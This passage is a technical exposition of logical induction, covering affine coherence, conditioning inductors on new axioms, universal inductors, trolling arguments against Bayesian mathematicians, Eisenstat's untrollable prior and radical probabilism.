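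As with prg, the inductor can assign the right probabilities to individual sentences without being certain of the corresponding law. "The fraction of 7s among these digits approaches one tenth" is itself a sentence of arithmetic. If PA can't prove it, its limiting probability is below 1, even though the probability that each new digit is a 7 starts out near one tenth.

### How daily beliefs, the limit and the truth fit together

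Provability induction concerns one sequence at a time. A more general theorem, affine coherence, concerns portfolios. Let A_n be a portfolio of shares and cash for each n, such as "one share of φn, minus two shares of ψn, plus 50 cents". A program must be able to write the portfolios out quickly, possibly using the market's prices, and their sizes must have a common bound. Each completion W of the theory gives A_n a definite value W(A_n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

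lim inf (min over W of W(A_n)) ≤ lim inf P∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n).

The lim inf of a sequence is the highest level that the sequence eventually stays above, give or take any positive margin, and the lim sup is the lowest level that it eventually stays below, with the same allowance. So if the portfolios are worth between $2 and $3 in every completion, their limiting prices are in that range too, and the price of A_n on day n eventually stays within any given margin of it.

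The first inequality holds because P∞ is a weighted average over completions. For the second, suppose the limiting price of every A_n is at least 60 cents, but A_n costs less than 40 cents on day n for infinitely many n. A trader can buy such an A_n, wait for its price to rise to nearly 60 cents, sell it and look for another. The trader profits from the change in price and needs no proofs, so the theorem also covers sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

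The sum of the day-n prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" approaches 1, as inductive coherence requires. The theorem also covers other cases. For example, if exactly three of the nth sentences in seven sequences are true for every n, the sum of their day-n prices approaches 3. A share of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is worth a dollar in every completion, so its value has to be the same at all three levels. A share of "prg never fails" is worth a dollar in some completions and nothing in others, so the theorem only implies that its price is between 0 and 1.

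Affine coherence doesn't guarantee that a sentence's price on day n is close to its limit. The nth π sentence has a price of about 0.1 on day n, and its price converges to 0 or 1. This is consistent with the theorem because the limiting prices of the π sentences have a lim inf of 0 and a lim sup of 1.

### Which uses need the general law?

Levine describes an agent that faces an unfamiliar program and needs graded confidence in what it will do before any proof is available. The agent needs to predict the program's output on the next input, rather than know whether some law holds for all inputs. Provability induction is the right kind of guarantee for this, but it applies to sequences of sentences and doesn't bound when their prices become good, so it guarantees nothing about the price of "prg(32) = 17" on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues respond that such a sentence belongs to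 many sequences, such as "prg(n) = 17" and "prg(32) = n", and that good prices on all of these should help with the single case. This is a reasonable expectation, but it is not a theorem.

Someone who will run a program many times needs more than confidence in each instance. If the chance of failure on day n were 1/n, it would approach 0, but we should still expect about seven failures between day 1,000 and day 1,000,000. The sentences with f(n) deal with this because each one covers all the inputs up to a bound. A logical inductor therefore eventually provides what we need for any use whose horizon we can compute in advance.

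Some questions are about the general law itself, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An inductor over PA gives the right answer in the limit if PA proves or refutes the claim. If the claim is true but PA can't prove it, its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and depends on the inductor's traders and budgets.

It also matters when we want to use the law as a premise. PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to "PA does not prove Con(PA)", since an inconsistent theory proves everything and a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. An inductor that gives Con(PA) a limiting probability of 0.3 therefore also gives 0.3 to "PA does not prove Con(PA)", which is the conclusion of Gödel's second theorem for PA. Learning that no short proof of Con(PA) exists doesn't raise this probability, because the inductor is already certain of that in the limit.

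Mercier and colleagues quote Putnam's description of an inductive logic as a design for a learning machine that extrapolates regularities from data. Logical inductors do this, but they need not give a high probability to a true law that the theory can't prove, however many of its instances they have learned to expect.

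## What happens when a logical inductor is conditioned on a sentence?

A logical inductor over PA assigns Con(PA) a probability below 1 even in the limit, but we can condition on Con(PA) to find what it would believe if Con(PA) were true. The probability of φ conditional on ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that applying this formula to a logical inductor's daily prices gives the prices of a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom.

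### Conditional prices

The conditional price of φ given ψ on day n, written P_n(φ | ψ), is

P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

if "φ and ψ" costs less than ψ, and 1 otherwise. For example, if ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10, the conditional price of φ is 25 cents.

The definition caps conditional prices at 1 because daily prices can be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that needs more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for some pair of sentences. On day 17 it might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at only 0.01, and dividing the first price by the second would give φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ. The definition also gives every sentence a conditional price of 1 on any day when ψ has a price of 0. They call this choice nonstandard but convenient, and suggest defending it by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction.

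Even with this cap, the sequence of conditional prices for a fixed ψ is a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added, so all the earlier results apply to it. Suppose we condition an inductor over PA on Con(PA). Eventually, the conditional prices of theorems of the stronger theory, PA + Con(PA), become high before their proofs appear. In the limit, the conditional price of Con(PA) is 1, but the conditional price of the consistency of PA + Con(PA) is below 1, because that theory can't prove its own consistency.

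The theorem also covers infinitely many new axioms, if a program can write out the nth one in time polynomial in n. On day n we condition on the conjunction of the first n new axioms. The resulting prices form a logical inductor over Γ together with all the new axioms.

### Building a conditional bet

The proof shows that if an efficient trader, A, could exploit the conditional prices, we could use it to construct an efficient trader, B, that exploits the original ones. Since the original prices belong to a logical inductor, B can't exist, and so neither can A.

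B can't trade at conditional prices, because the original market doesn't offer them. But it can build an equivalent bet from shares in "φ and ψ" and shares in ψ. At the prices above, suppose A buys one share of φ at the conditional price of 25 cents. B then buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 10 cents and sells a quarter of a share of ψ, also for 10 cents.

| Truth assignment | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
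| ψ true, φ true | 75¢ | $1 − 25¢ = 75¢ |
| ψ true, φ false | −25¢ | −25¢ |
| ψ false | Ruled out by the axiom ψ | 0 |

B's bet matches A's when ψ is true and is void, with no gain or loss, when ψ is false. The assignments that give A unlimited gains are also allowed in the original market, so B's gains are unlimited too.

The cap needs separate treatment. On day 17, the ratio of the prices is 12, but A trades φ at the capped price of one dollar. If A sells a share at that price, B can sell one share of "φ and ψ" for 12 cents and buy 12 shares of ψ with the money. If ψ is true, B receives $12 and owes at most $1, so it does better than A. A can't profit from buying at one dollar, so B leaves out such purchases. To keep its orders continuous, B phases them out as the ratio rises from 1 to slightly above 1, which costs it at most 2^−n dollars on day n, or less than a dollar over all days.

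B also has to compute the conditional prices that A's orders depend on, which involves dividing by the price of ψ. If that price could get arbitrarily close to 0, tiny changes in it would cause large jumps in the ratio, and B's orders would not be continuous. (The published formula for this step takes the larger of 1 and the ratio. This must be a misprint, because capping the ratio at 1 means taking the smaller.)

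Non-dogmatism prevents this, because the limiting price of ψ is positive if Γ doesn't refute ψ. If that limit is 2 cents, for example, then ψ costs more than 1 cent on all but finitely many days, and B can safely divide by the price of ψ or 1 cent, whichever is larger. The exceptional days don't matter, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor.

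With a list of new axioms, B divides by the price of a longer conjunction each day, so all these prices need a single positive lower bound. Uniform non-dogmatism provides such a bound for the limiting prices. Affine coherence, from the previous section, then extends it to the price of the nth conjunction on day n, again with finitely many exceptions.

A list also creates a new risk, because an assignment might make ψ1 to ψ9 true and ψ10 false. B's bets from the first nine days then count, but its later bets are void, so its net worth on this assignment stays where it was on day 9. The new axioms had not yet ruled out the assignment on that day, so A's limit on losses applied to it, and B can be at most a dollar worse off than A.

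### Where the conditional prices end up

If Γ doesn't refute ψ, P_n(φ | ψ) converges to

P∞(φ and ψ) / P∞(ψ).

The numerator and denominator both converge, and by non-dogmatism the denominator doesn't converge to 0. The cap makes no difference in the limit, because coherence keeps the ratio from exceeding 1. Conditioning discards the completions that don't contain ψ and rescales the weights of the rest to add up to 1.

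For example, suppose an inductor over PA has limiting probabilities of 0.3 for Con(PA) and 0.12 for Con(ZFC). PA proves that Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA), so their conjunction also has limiting probability 0.12. The limiting probability of Con(ZFC) given Con(PA) is therefore 0.12/0.3, or 0.4.

A dogmatic procedure's conditional prices may not converge. Suppose its price for ψ on day n is 1/n, and its price for "φ and ψ" is 1/n on odd days and 1/(2n) on even days. Both prices converge to 0, but the conditional price of φ given ψ alternates between 100% and 50% forever. Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism an inductive property because it lets us condition on sentences that nobody has proved or disproved.

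For a list of new axioms, affine coherence implies that the day-n price of the conjunction of the first n axioms converges to the total weight of the completions that contain the whole list. If we add φ to each conjunction, the price converges to the weight of those completions that also contain φ. The conditional price of φ therefore converges to φ's share of the total weight. In the raven example, if we condition on one more instance each day, the conditional price of "everything is R" converges to the 80% ceiling found earlier.

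### From pure logic to PA

We can use the theorem to build a logical inductor over PA from one over pure logic in the language of arithmetic, by conditioning the prices on day n on the first n axioms of PA. If we also condition on the negation of Con(PA), the same original prices yield a logical inductor over PA + ¬Con(PA) instead.

The same method fails for Solomonoff's prior, as we saw earlier, because that prior gives the completions of PA no weight.

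### Universal inductors

*Universal inductors* goes further, starting without even the laws for "for every" and "for some". A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings, with one distribution for each day. The probabilities it assigns to statements such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 8 is 0" must form a logical inductor relative to a deductive process that never outputs anything. To get an inductor for PA, we match each basic sentence of arithmetic with a bit and condition each day on whatever a theorem prover for PA has proved so far. With a prover for ZFC, the same universal inductor gives an inductor for ZFC.

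A universal inductor's prices come from a probability distribution every day, so "φ and ψ" never has a higher price than ψ, and conditional probabilities can't exceed 100%. The usual algorithm doesn't produce such prices, because it adjusts each sentence's price separately. *Universal inductors* states that a similar construction works but doesn't give it. That left a gap in the proof, since it isn't obvious that the usual argument still holds when some strings have probability 0.

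The construction uses the same combined trader as before. Let f be the highest index of any bit that the trader's program for day n mentions. MarketMaker looks for a distribution over the 2^f strings of length f and treats every later bit as a fair coin. We can rewrite any order as an order for shares in whole strings. With two bits, for instance, a share in "bit 1 is 1" is the same as one share in the string 10 and one in the string 11.

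The usual rule cuts each price off at 0 and 1, so the resulting prices might not add up to 1. The new rule instead adds the trader's orders to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest distribution. By Brouwer's theorem, this rule leaves at least one distribution unchanged.

If every string has positive probability in this distribution, the trader must order the same number of shares in each. Those shares together pay exactly what they cost, so the trader gains nothing. But the orders can differ if some string has probability 0. Suppose the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the trader buys two shares in each of the first three and sells one in 11. The rule leaves this distribution unchanged too. The trader pays $2 and gets back $2 if the string is 00, 01 or 10. If it is 11, the trader gets nothing back and owes another dollar. The trader can't profit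 in this example, but to complete the argument we have to show that it never can.

Suppose the trader orders more shares in string a than in string b, and b has positive probability. Moving a little probability from b to a would then bring the distribution closer to the rule's target point, so it wasn't the nearest distribution. The trader must therefore order some equal number c of shares in every string with positive probability, and at most c in the others. This order is equivalent to c shares in every string, which is the same as cash, plus sales of shares priced at zero. Neither can make a profit. As in the usual algorithm, a search then finds fractions close enough to these probabilities to keep the trader's gains tiny.

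*Universal inductors* expresses the hope that the framework will help with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one design that didn't work. The design treated an agent's uncertainty about which theory its bits encode as if it were uncertainty about the results of computations.

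### Conditioning on ψ and assuming ψ

We can get a logical inductor for Γ + ψ from the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues either by running it over Γ and conditioning on ψ, or by giving it ψ as an axiom from the start. The theorem doesn't imply that the two methods produce the same prices. Even the limits can differ on sentences that Γ + ψ leaves undecided, because the criterion doesn't determine a unique limit.

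The loss limits on traders are one reason for the difference. Suppose a trader is $10 ahead on every assignment where ψ is true but has reached its loss limit on some assignment where ψ is false. In the run over Γ, that assignment has not been ruled out, so the algorithm stops this copy of the trader. In the run over Γ + ψ, the axiom ψ rules the assignment out, so the copy keeps trading. The two markets then receive different orders and may settle on different prices.

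We can't infer from a conditional price of 40% for Con(ZFC) given Con(PA) what the algorithm would have believed if we had made Con(PA) an axiom.

### Impossible suppositions

If Γ refutes ψ, the theorem still holds but is trivial. From some day on, no truth assignment is consistent with both ψ and the theorems released so far. No trader can then gain anything in the conditional market, so any prices satisfy the criterion, including a constant 70 cents for every sentence.

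In the original market, the prices of ψ and "φ and ψ" both approach 0, and the criterion doesn't constrain their ratio. For instance, a logical inductor may price both at exactly 0 once ψ has been refuted. By the convention for division by zero, φ and "not φ" then both have a conditional price of 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem to illustrate what we might want instead. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, they would have said that some elliptic curves are not modular, which is a specific and surprising claim. After the proof in 1994, "1 = 2" became a formally correct answer too. The 1993 answer seems better, and mathematicians reason this way whenever they try to refute a conjecture by working out its consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor's beliefs conditional on a sentence to be reasonable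 if the sentence takes a long time to refute, but they have not proved this.

A partial argument supports their expectation. Let ψ be "Fermat's last theorem is false" and φ be "some elliptic curve is not modular". Suppose the deductive process releases "ψ implies φ" on day 100 and refutes ψ on day 1,000,000. Between those days, "φ and ψ" is worth the same as ψ on every truth assignment consistent with what the process has released. If ψ costs 20 cents and "φ and ψ" only 10, the conditional price of φ is 50% when it should be 100%. A trader can then buy "φ and ψ", sell ψ and keep 10 cents without risk. If this trader is tenth on the algorithm's list, the bound from the discussion of computability allows fewer than 61,440 days with this mispricing.

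But the incentive to correct the error shrinks as the price of ψ falls. If ψ costs a hundredth of a cent, the trader earns only half of that from the same mistake. Once ψ is refuted, bets conditional on ψ are void on every truth assignment still consistent with what has been proved, so no trader can profit by correcting the prices of those bets.

This matters for theories of decision-making. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need to reason about counterpossibles, which are logically impossible suppositions. If a deterministic program will choose its first option, a theory that can prove what the program's code does refutes "the program chooses its second option". But the program still has to consider what would happen if it chose the second option.

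In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives an example where this goes wrong. Each day an agent outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that number as its payoff. It picks the output with the higher conditional expected payoff. It ought to learn to output 10, but with some logical inductors it doesn't. A rich trader can bet that the payoff would be terrible if the agent output 10, which lowers that conditional expectation, so the agent outputs 5. The trader's bets are then void, and it can make them again the next day. The trader would lose money only if the agent output 10.

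## Is a logical inductor's day-to-day learning Bayesian?

Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, but the inductor's own day-to-day learning need not work by conditioning, and in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, it doesn't. If it did, there would be one probability distribution P, fixed before the first day, and the price of any sentence φ on day n would be P(φ | D_n), the probability of φ given all the theorems released by then.

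### Why one fixed prior is not enough

If P is coherent relative to PA, it gives every theorem of PA probability 1 from the start. Conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes nothing, so a reasoner with this prior would learn nothing from proofs. Learning is possible if P is coherent only relative to a weaker logic, such as the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner can then doubt a theorem until it is proved.

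But conditioning can't raise a sentence's probability from 0, as we saw with Cromwell's rule, and a logical inductor's price for a sentence can go from 0 one day to 0.6 the next. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues makes such jumps, because it prices nearly every sentence at 0 to start with and later raises the price of all those that the theory doesn't refute. So no prior, computable or not, could produce its prices by conditioning.

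A universal inductor's prices come from a probability distribution over bit strings every day, but it doesn't learn by conditioning either. Its deductive process releases nothing, so conditioning would leave it with the same computable distribution forever. But uniform non-dogmatism implies that in the limit it gives the set of completions of PA positive probability, which no computable distribution does. Its prices must therefore change infinitely often, even though it receives no theorems. We can turn it into an inductor for PA by conditioning each day on the theorems released so far, but this applies Bayes' rule to a different prior each day.

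Every fixed computable prior gives the completions of PA probability 0, so if we use one to reason about arithmetic, its conditional probabilities may never settle, as we saw with Solomonoff's prior.

### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Demski showed how bad this can get in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The troll of the title chooses which theorems to show a mathematician, and in what order, but never shows a false one. The simplest version of the result, due mainly to Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the mathematician's prior:

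- A program can compute its probabilities.
- It obeys the laws of probability relative to the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- It gives no theorem of PA probability 0.

The mathematician learns only by conditioning on the theorems shown. The troll can then push the probability of any sentence x as low or as high as it likes, as long as that probability starts strictly between 0 and 1 and nobody has proved or refuted x.

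To push x down, the troll looks for a theorem t whose probability given x is at most ½. There must be one. If every theorem had a probability above ½ given x, then every refutable sentence would have a probability below ½, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then collect the sentences whose probability given x is above ½, and this set would contain every theorem and no refutable sentence. No program can produce such a set. (For simplicity, this assumes that the program computes the probabilities exactly.)

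The troll now shows the mathematician the sentence "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is a theorem. Suppose x has probability 0.5, and t has probability 0.5 given x. The theorem rules out the case where x is true and t is false, which had probability 0.25. That leaves 0.25 for x and 0.5 for "not x", so the probability of x falls to 1/3 and the odds on x halve.

Conditioning gives a new computable prior, so the troll can repeat the trick. After ten rounds, the odds on x are 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. Twenty rounds on "not x" then bring x up to 99.9%. If the prior gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA, and x is independent of PA, the troll can keep driving the probability of x down and up forever. It can also alternate its theorems with those of an ordinary theorem prover, so that the mathematician eventually sees everything that PA proves and still never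 settles on a probability for x.

Demski gives a real example of the downward push. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that we can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may start to doubt the axiom when they learn that it implies the paradox.

The problem also affects sentences that eventually get settled. A troll can make the mathematician almost certain that x is false shortly before proving x. Conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t doesn't help either. Demski had hoped it would, and used a logic of provability in which whatever is provable is true, but a similar argument still works. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called this choice of logic highly questionable as a model of limited reasoning.

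The troll cannot keep a logical inductor's price for x swinging forever. Suppose the troll is a program that reads each day's prices before choosing the next theorem, and eventually releases every theorem of PA. It is then a deductive process, and the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues works for any deductive process. Each time the price of x rises from below 40 cents to above 60, the trader from the convergence proof makes at least 10 cents. If that trader is tenth on the algorithm's list, the bound worked out earlier allows fewer than 61,440 such swings, whatever order the theorems come in.

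The troll assumes that beliefs change only by conditioning. The inductor's beliefs also change in other ways, and this protects it. It can still meet the troll's assumptions about its daily beliefs. They are computable, and they can also obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", as they do when we condition a universal inductor on D_n each day.

### Eisenstat's prior

A Bayesian can also avoid this problem by taking account of where the theorems come from. If a friend shows you only the blue balls from a ball pit, you shouldn't conclude that nearly all the balls are blue. The mathematician in the trolling argument makes the same mistake by ignoring how "x implies t" was selected.

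Sam Eisenstat found a prior that uses this idea, and Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The construction starts with a probability μ(S) > 0 for every sentence S, and these add up to 1. It then draws a random list of sentences from μ, as Demski did in 2012, but rejects a sentence only if it contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of S is again the chance that the list contains it. Eisenstat also treats the list's order as the order in which the mathematician learns the sentences. When the seventh theorem arrives, the mathematician conditions on "the seventh sentence drawn is this one", not just on the theorem being true.

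After seeing any number of theorems, the mathematician therefore expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw from μ. If the theorems so far don't settle x, that draw could be x, so the probability of x is at least μ(x). Likewise, it is at most 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 1/1000, no troll can push the probability of x outside the range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

The probabilities also converge. Suppose μ(x) is 1/1000 and the theorems never prove or disprove x. We choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and leaves out only 1/100,000 of μ. A draw from μ is then a hundred times likelier to be x than to be a sentence outside the set, so x almost certainly comes up before any sentence outside the set does. When x comes up, the process settles it by either accepting it or rejecting it because earlier draws contradict it. The probability of x therefore depends almost entirely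 on how the sentences in the set constrain each other. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to these sentences, so after some day no new theorem rules out another assignment, and later theorems make almost no difference to the probability of x.

The limit depends only on which sentences nature reveals, not on their order. If nature reveals exactly the theorems of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution over the completions of PA. This doesn't contradict the trolling result, because the mathematician conditions on each theorem's position in the list as well as its truth. A fixed, computable prior can therefore have a coherent, non-dogmatic limit if we condition it on these positions too.

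Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, raised two objections. One is that the bounds protect most sentences only weakly. At most a hundred sentences can have a μ of 1% or more, so the bounds allow the probability of every other sentence to swing between 1% and 99%. These swings can do a lot of damage before convergence forces them to stop.

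The other objection is that the mathematician only pretends that nature draws from μ. After a thousand theorems of one kind, it still expects the next to be an ordinary draw from μ. This seems to me the more serious fault, since a reasoner should learn from patterns in what gets proved. Provability induction guarantees that a logical inductor does. Demski still called logical induction the "gold standard". *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends Eisenstat's prior to other constraints, such as trusting the output of a particular program, by also throwing out lists of theorems that violate them.

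A more ambitious Bayesian would try to learn how the source selects its theorems. Demski doubts this is practical. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, he points out that a troll with little computing power doesn't need to halve the odds with each theorem. If each one cuts them by only a tenth, seven theorems still more than halve them. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, he argues that drawing the right conclusions from selected facts can take an enormous amount of computation, even when the selecting program is so simple that the listener can predict what it will reveal next. This argument applies to listeners who give some probability to every list of statements that a program could produce.

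### What takes the place of Bayes' rule

A Bayesian's beliefs today are an average of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow. Suppose a detective thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow's fingerprint test will match Miss Scarlet. A match would make her 90% sure that Scarlet is the murderer, and no match would lower that to 20%. Her probability today must then be 55%, halfway between the two. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow on average, she should already be more confident now.

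This rule doesn't involve evidence, so it also makes sense for a reasoner who changes its mind by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors satisfy an approximate form of it.

To state it, we need the inductor's expectation of a number, such as the output of a slow program. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that the theory defines. The expectation of X on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n − 1)/n)].

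If the inductor is sure that X is 0.6, then on day 4 it is sure that X is above 0, ¼ and ½ but not above ¾, so its expectation, the average of its prices for those four claims, is 0.75. By day 1,000 the grid is finer and the expectation is 0.6. An average of prices can't exceed 1. Multiplying possible values by their probabilities could give a total above 1 early on, because the inductor might assign high probabilities to several ranges for X that can't all be right.

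Now let f(n) be some later day, such as n + 1 or 2^n, that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). The inductor's price on day f(n) is the output of a program, so on day n it can have an expectation for that price. For every quickly computable sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, the difference between

P_n(φn) and E_n("the price of φn on day f(n)")

approaches 0 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "no expected net update". A more general theorem, "expected future expectations", replaces the sentences by numbers between 0 and 1. Today's expectation of X then approaches today's expectation of the later expectation of X.

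Another trade gives the idea of a proof. Suppose that for infinitely many n, the price of φn on day n is 50 cents, while the inductor's expectation of its price on day f(n) is 60 cents. That expectation is the price of a bundle of shares that will pay out roughly φn's price on day f(n). A trader buys φn for 50 cents and sells the bundle for 60. On day f(n) it sells φn for the going price, say 35 cents. Once the deductive process has computed that price, the trader owes about 35 cents on the bundle, so it keeps about 10 cents. It would have kept the same amount if the price had risen to 90. The trader then waits for another chance to make the same trade.

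The theorem limits only the price changes that the inductor can predict. A price may still jump from 0 to 0.6 on a particular day. Unlike Bayes' rule, the theorem doesn't provide a rule for computing tomorrow's prices from today's.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a conditional version called self-trust, in which the inductor treats its own later confidence as good evidence. Suppose it assigns φ a probability of 30% today. Its current probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ more than 95%, is roughly at least 95%.

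The exact statement has to allow for sentences about the later price itself. Let φn be equivalent to "the price of φn on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If that price turns out to be 50 cents or more, φn is false, so the inductor shouldn't trust its later self here. The theorem gets around this by replacing the sharp condition "the price will be above p" with a weight w that rises gradually from 0, when the later price is p, to 1, when it is p + δ. It then reads

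E_n(w × [1 if φn is true, 0 if not]) ≥ p × E_n(w),

with an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, the inductor thinks the paradoxical sentence very unlikely. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it answers about 50%.

The trolled mathematician also obeys the detective's rule exactly. She doesn't expect the next theorem to lower x, but it does, again and again. A Bayesian's beliefs are guaranteed to converge only with probability 1 according to her own prior. The mathematician's prior gives probability 0 to the set of completions of PA, so the guarantee doesn't cover a stream of PA's theorems.

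### Radical probabilism

Demski connects this kind of learning to the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey, who called his view radical probabilism. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski breaks the standard Bayesian account of learning into separate assumptions. Besides the laws of probability and the usual formula for conditional probability, there are three:

- When we observe E, its probability becomes 1.
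- Observing E doesn't change the probability of anything else given E.
- Beliefs change only through observation.

Bayes' rule follows. Once E has probability 1, the new probability of A equals its new probability given E, which by the second assumption equals the old probability of A given E. By the third assumption, all learning happens this way.

Jeffrey rejected all three. In his well-known example, you look at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Your probabilities for green, blue and violet might change from 30%, 30% and 40% to 70%, 25% and 5%, but you haven't become certain of anything you could condition on. If you think the cloth will sell with probability 40% if it is green or blue and 80% if it is violet, your probability of a sale falls from 56% to 42%. This calculation keeps the probability of a sale given each colour fixed, but radical probabilism allows those probabilities to change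 too. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives a separate reason for letting them change, which is that when we learn that E is true, we may also change our minds about what makes it true.

A logical inductor violates all three assumptions as well. The criterion doesn't require it to price a theorem at a dollar on the day the proof arrives. Its conditional prices can change from one day to the next, and a universal inductor's prices keep changing even when there is nothing to observe. As Demski notes, a logical inductor goes further than Jeffrey because its daily beliefs obey the laws of probability only approximately.

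A Bayesian can object that the three assumptions are harmless if we choose the evidence carefully. You may be unsure of the cloth's colour, but you can be certain that your brain received a particular signal, and condition on that. Demski answers that the prior must then include a model of eyes, nerves, candlelight and anything else that could affect the signal. A reasoner smaller than the world it lives in can't have such a prior. This answer is stronger for logical uncertainty than for the cloth example, because a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking may have received no signal at all.

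The word "Bayesian" becomes nearly meaningless if we allow conditioning on imaginary evidence, because almost any change of belief can be described that way. Even this wouldn't cover a price that rises from 0, since conditioning can't raise a probability of 0.

Another objection concerns what radical probabilism requires in place of Bayes' rule. Demski argues that a rational reasoner's beliefs should converge, since otherwise someone could exploit the reasoner by buying low and selling high. But that trader might buy a share that never recovers, whereas the bookmaker in a traditional Dutch book is certain to win. Demski accepts this point. The argument still works if unlimited gains at limited risk count as exploitation, but that standard comes from the logical induction criterion, not from Jeffrey's philosophy.

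### Bayesians on logical learning

Philosophers were trying to fit logical learning into Bayesianism long before logical inductors. I. J. Good suggested in 1950 that limited reasoners should meet a weaker form of coherence, and Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops Hacking's idea. Its example is a student who has just learned truth tables and wants to know whether ((p → q) → p) → p is true for every p and q. It is, but she can rationally be unsure when she starts the table and grow more confident as she completes each of its four rows.

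Hacking calls a world personally possible for someone if nothing she has seen or worked out has ruled it out. A world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are finitely many primes may be personally possible for a beginner. The Dutch book argument shows that accepting bets that lose in every possible world is irrational. If we read "possible" as "personally possible", the argument no longer requires her to know every theorem, because she hasn't yet ruled out the worlds where some of them are false. Learning some logic rules out more worlds for her, just as looking out of the window does.

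The definition of a logical inductor uses much the same device, evaluating traders by the truth assignments that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. But it doesn't require the prices to be coherent over those assignments on any given day. Pettigrew's approach is more demanding day by day, and easier to defend for someone with opinions on a modest number of sentences. Those sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so if she conditions as she rules combinations out, her beliefs stop changing after finitely many steps. A troll needs an endless supply of new sentences, so it is a problem only when the prior covers a whole language.

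Logical learning also bears on the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had long known that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein found that general relativity explains the shift, physicists counted the shift as strong evidence for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, and conditioning on something with probability 1 doesn't change any probabilities.

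Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that they learned the logical fact that the theory entails the shift. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 20%, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it entails the shift if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. When she finds that it does entail the shift, her probability for the theory rises to 50%. The sentence she learns has to be about entailment, because she was already certain that the shift occurs, and therefore certain of the weaker claim "either the theory is false or the shift occurs".

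Garber's physicist conditions on a logical fact, as the trolled mathematician does, so Garber's solution has the same problem if we extend it to a computable prior over all of arithmetic. Ellery Eells found other flaws in the solution in 1990. Garrabrant and colleagues include the proper use of old evidence among their goals, but they consider it unclear how well their algorithm achieves this.

Other authors keep the Bayesian framework but allow only priors that a program can compute. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that this restriction makes the theory more realistic without losing much generality. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando had earlier proved that an agent with such a prior is guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly those data streams that are algorithmically random by the standards of that prior. Roughly, a stream is random in this sense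 if it passes every test for unusual patterns that a program could carry out. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), they use this theorem to answer sceptics who doubt that convergence results have any philosophical importance.

This answer is reassuring for tosses of a coin with a computable bias, but it doesn't extend to arithmetic. If we write a completion of PA as a string of bits, the string fails the test for randomness under every computable prior. This is because a program can list the finite beginnings that the theorems found so far still allow, and their total probability shrinks towards 0 as it finds more theorems. An agent with a computable prior who observes the truths of arithmetic one by one therefore sees a sequence that the convergence theorem excludes.
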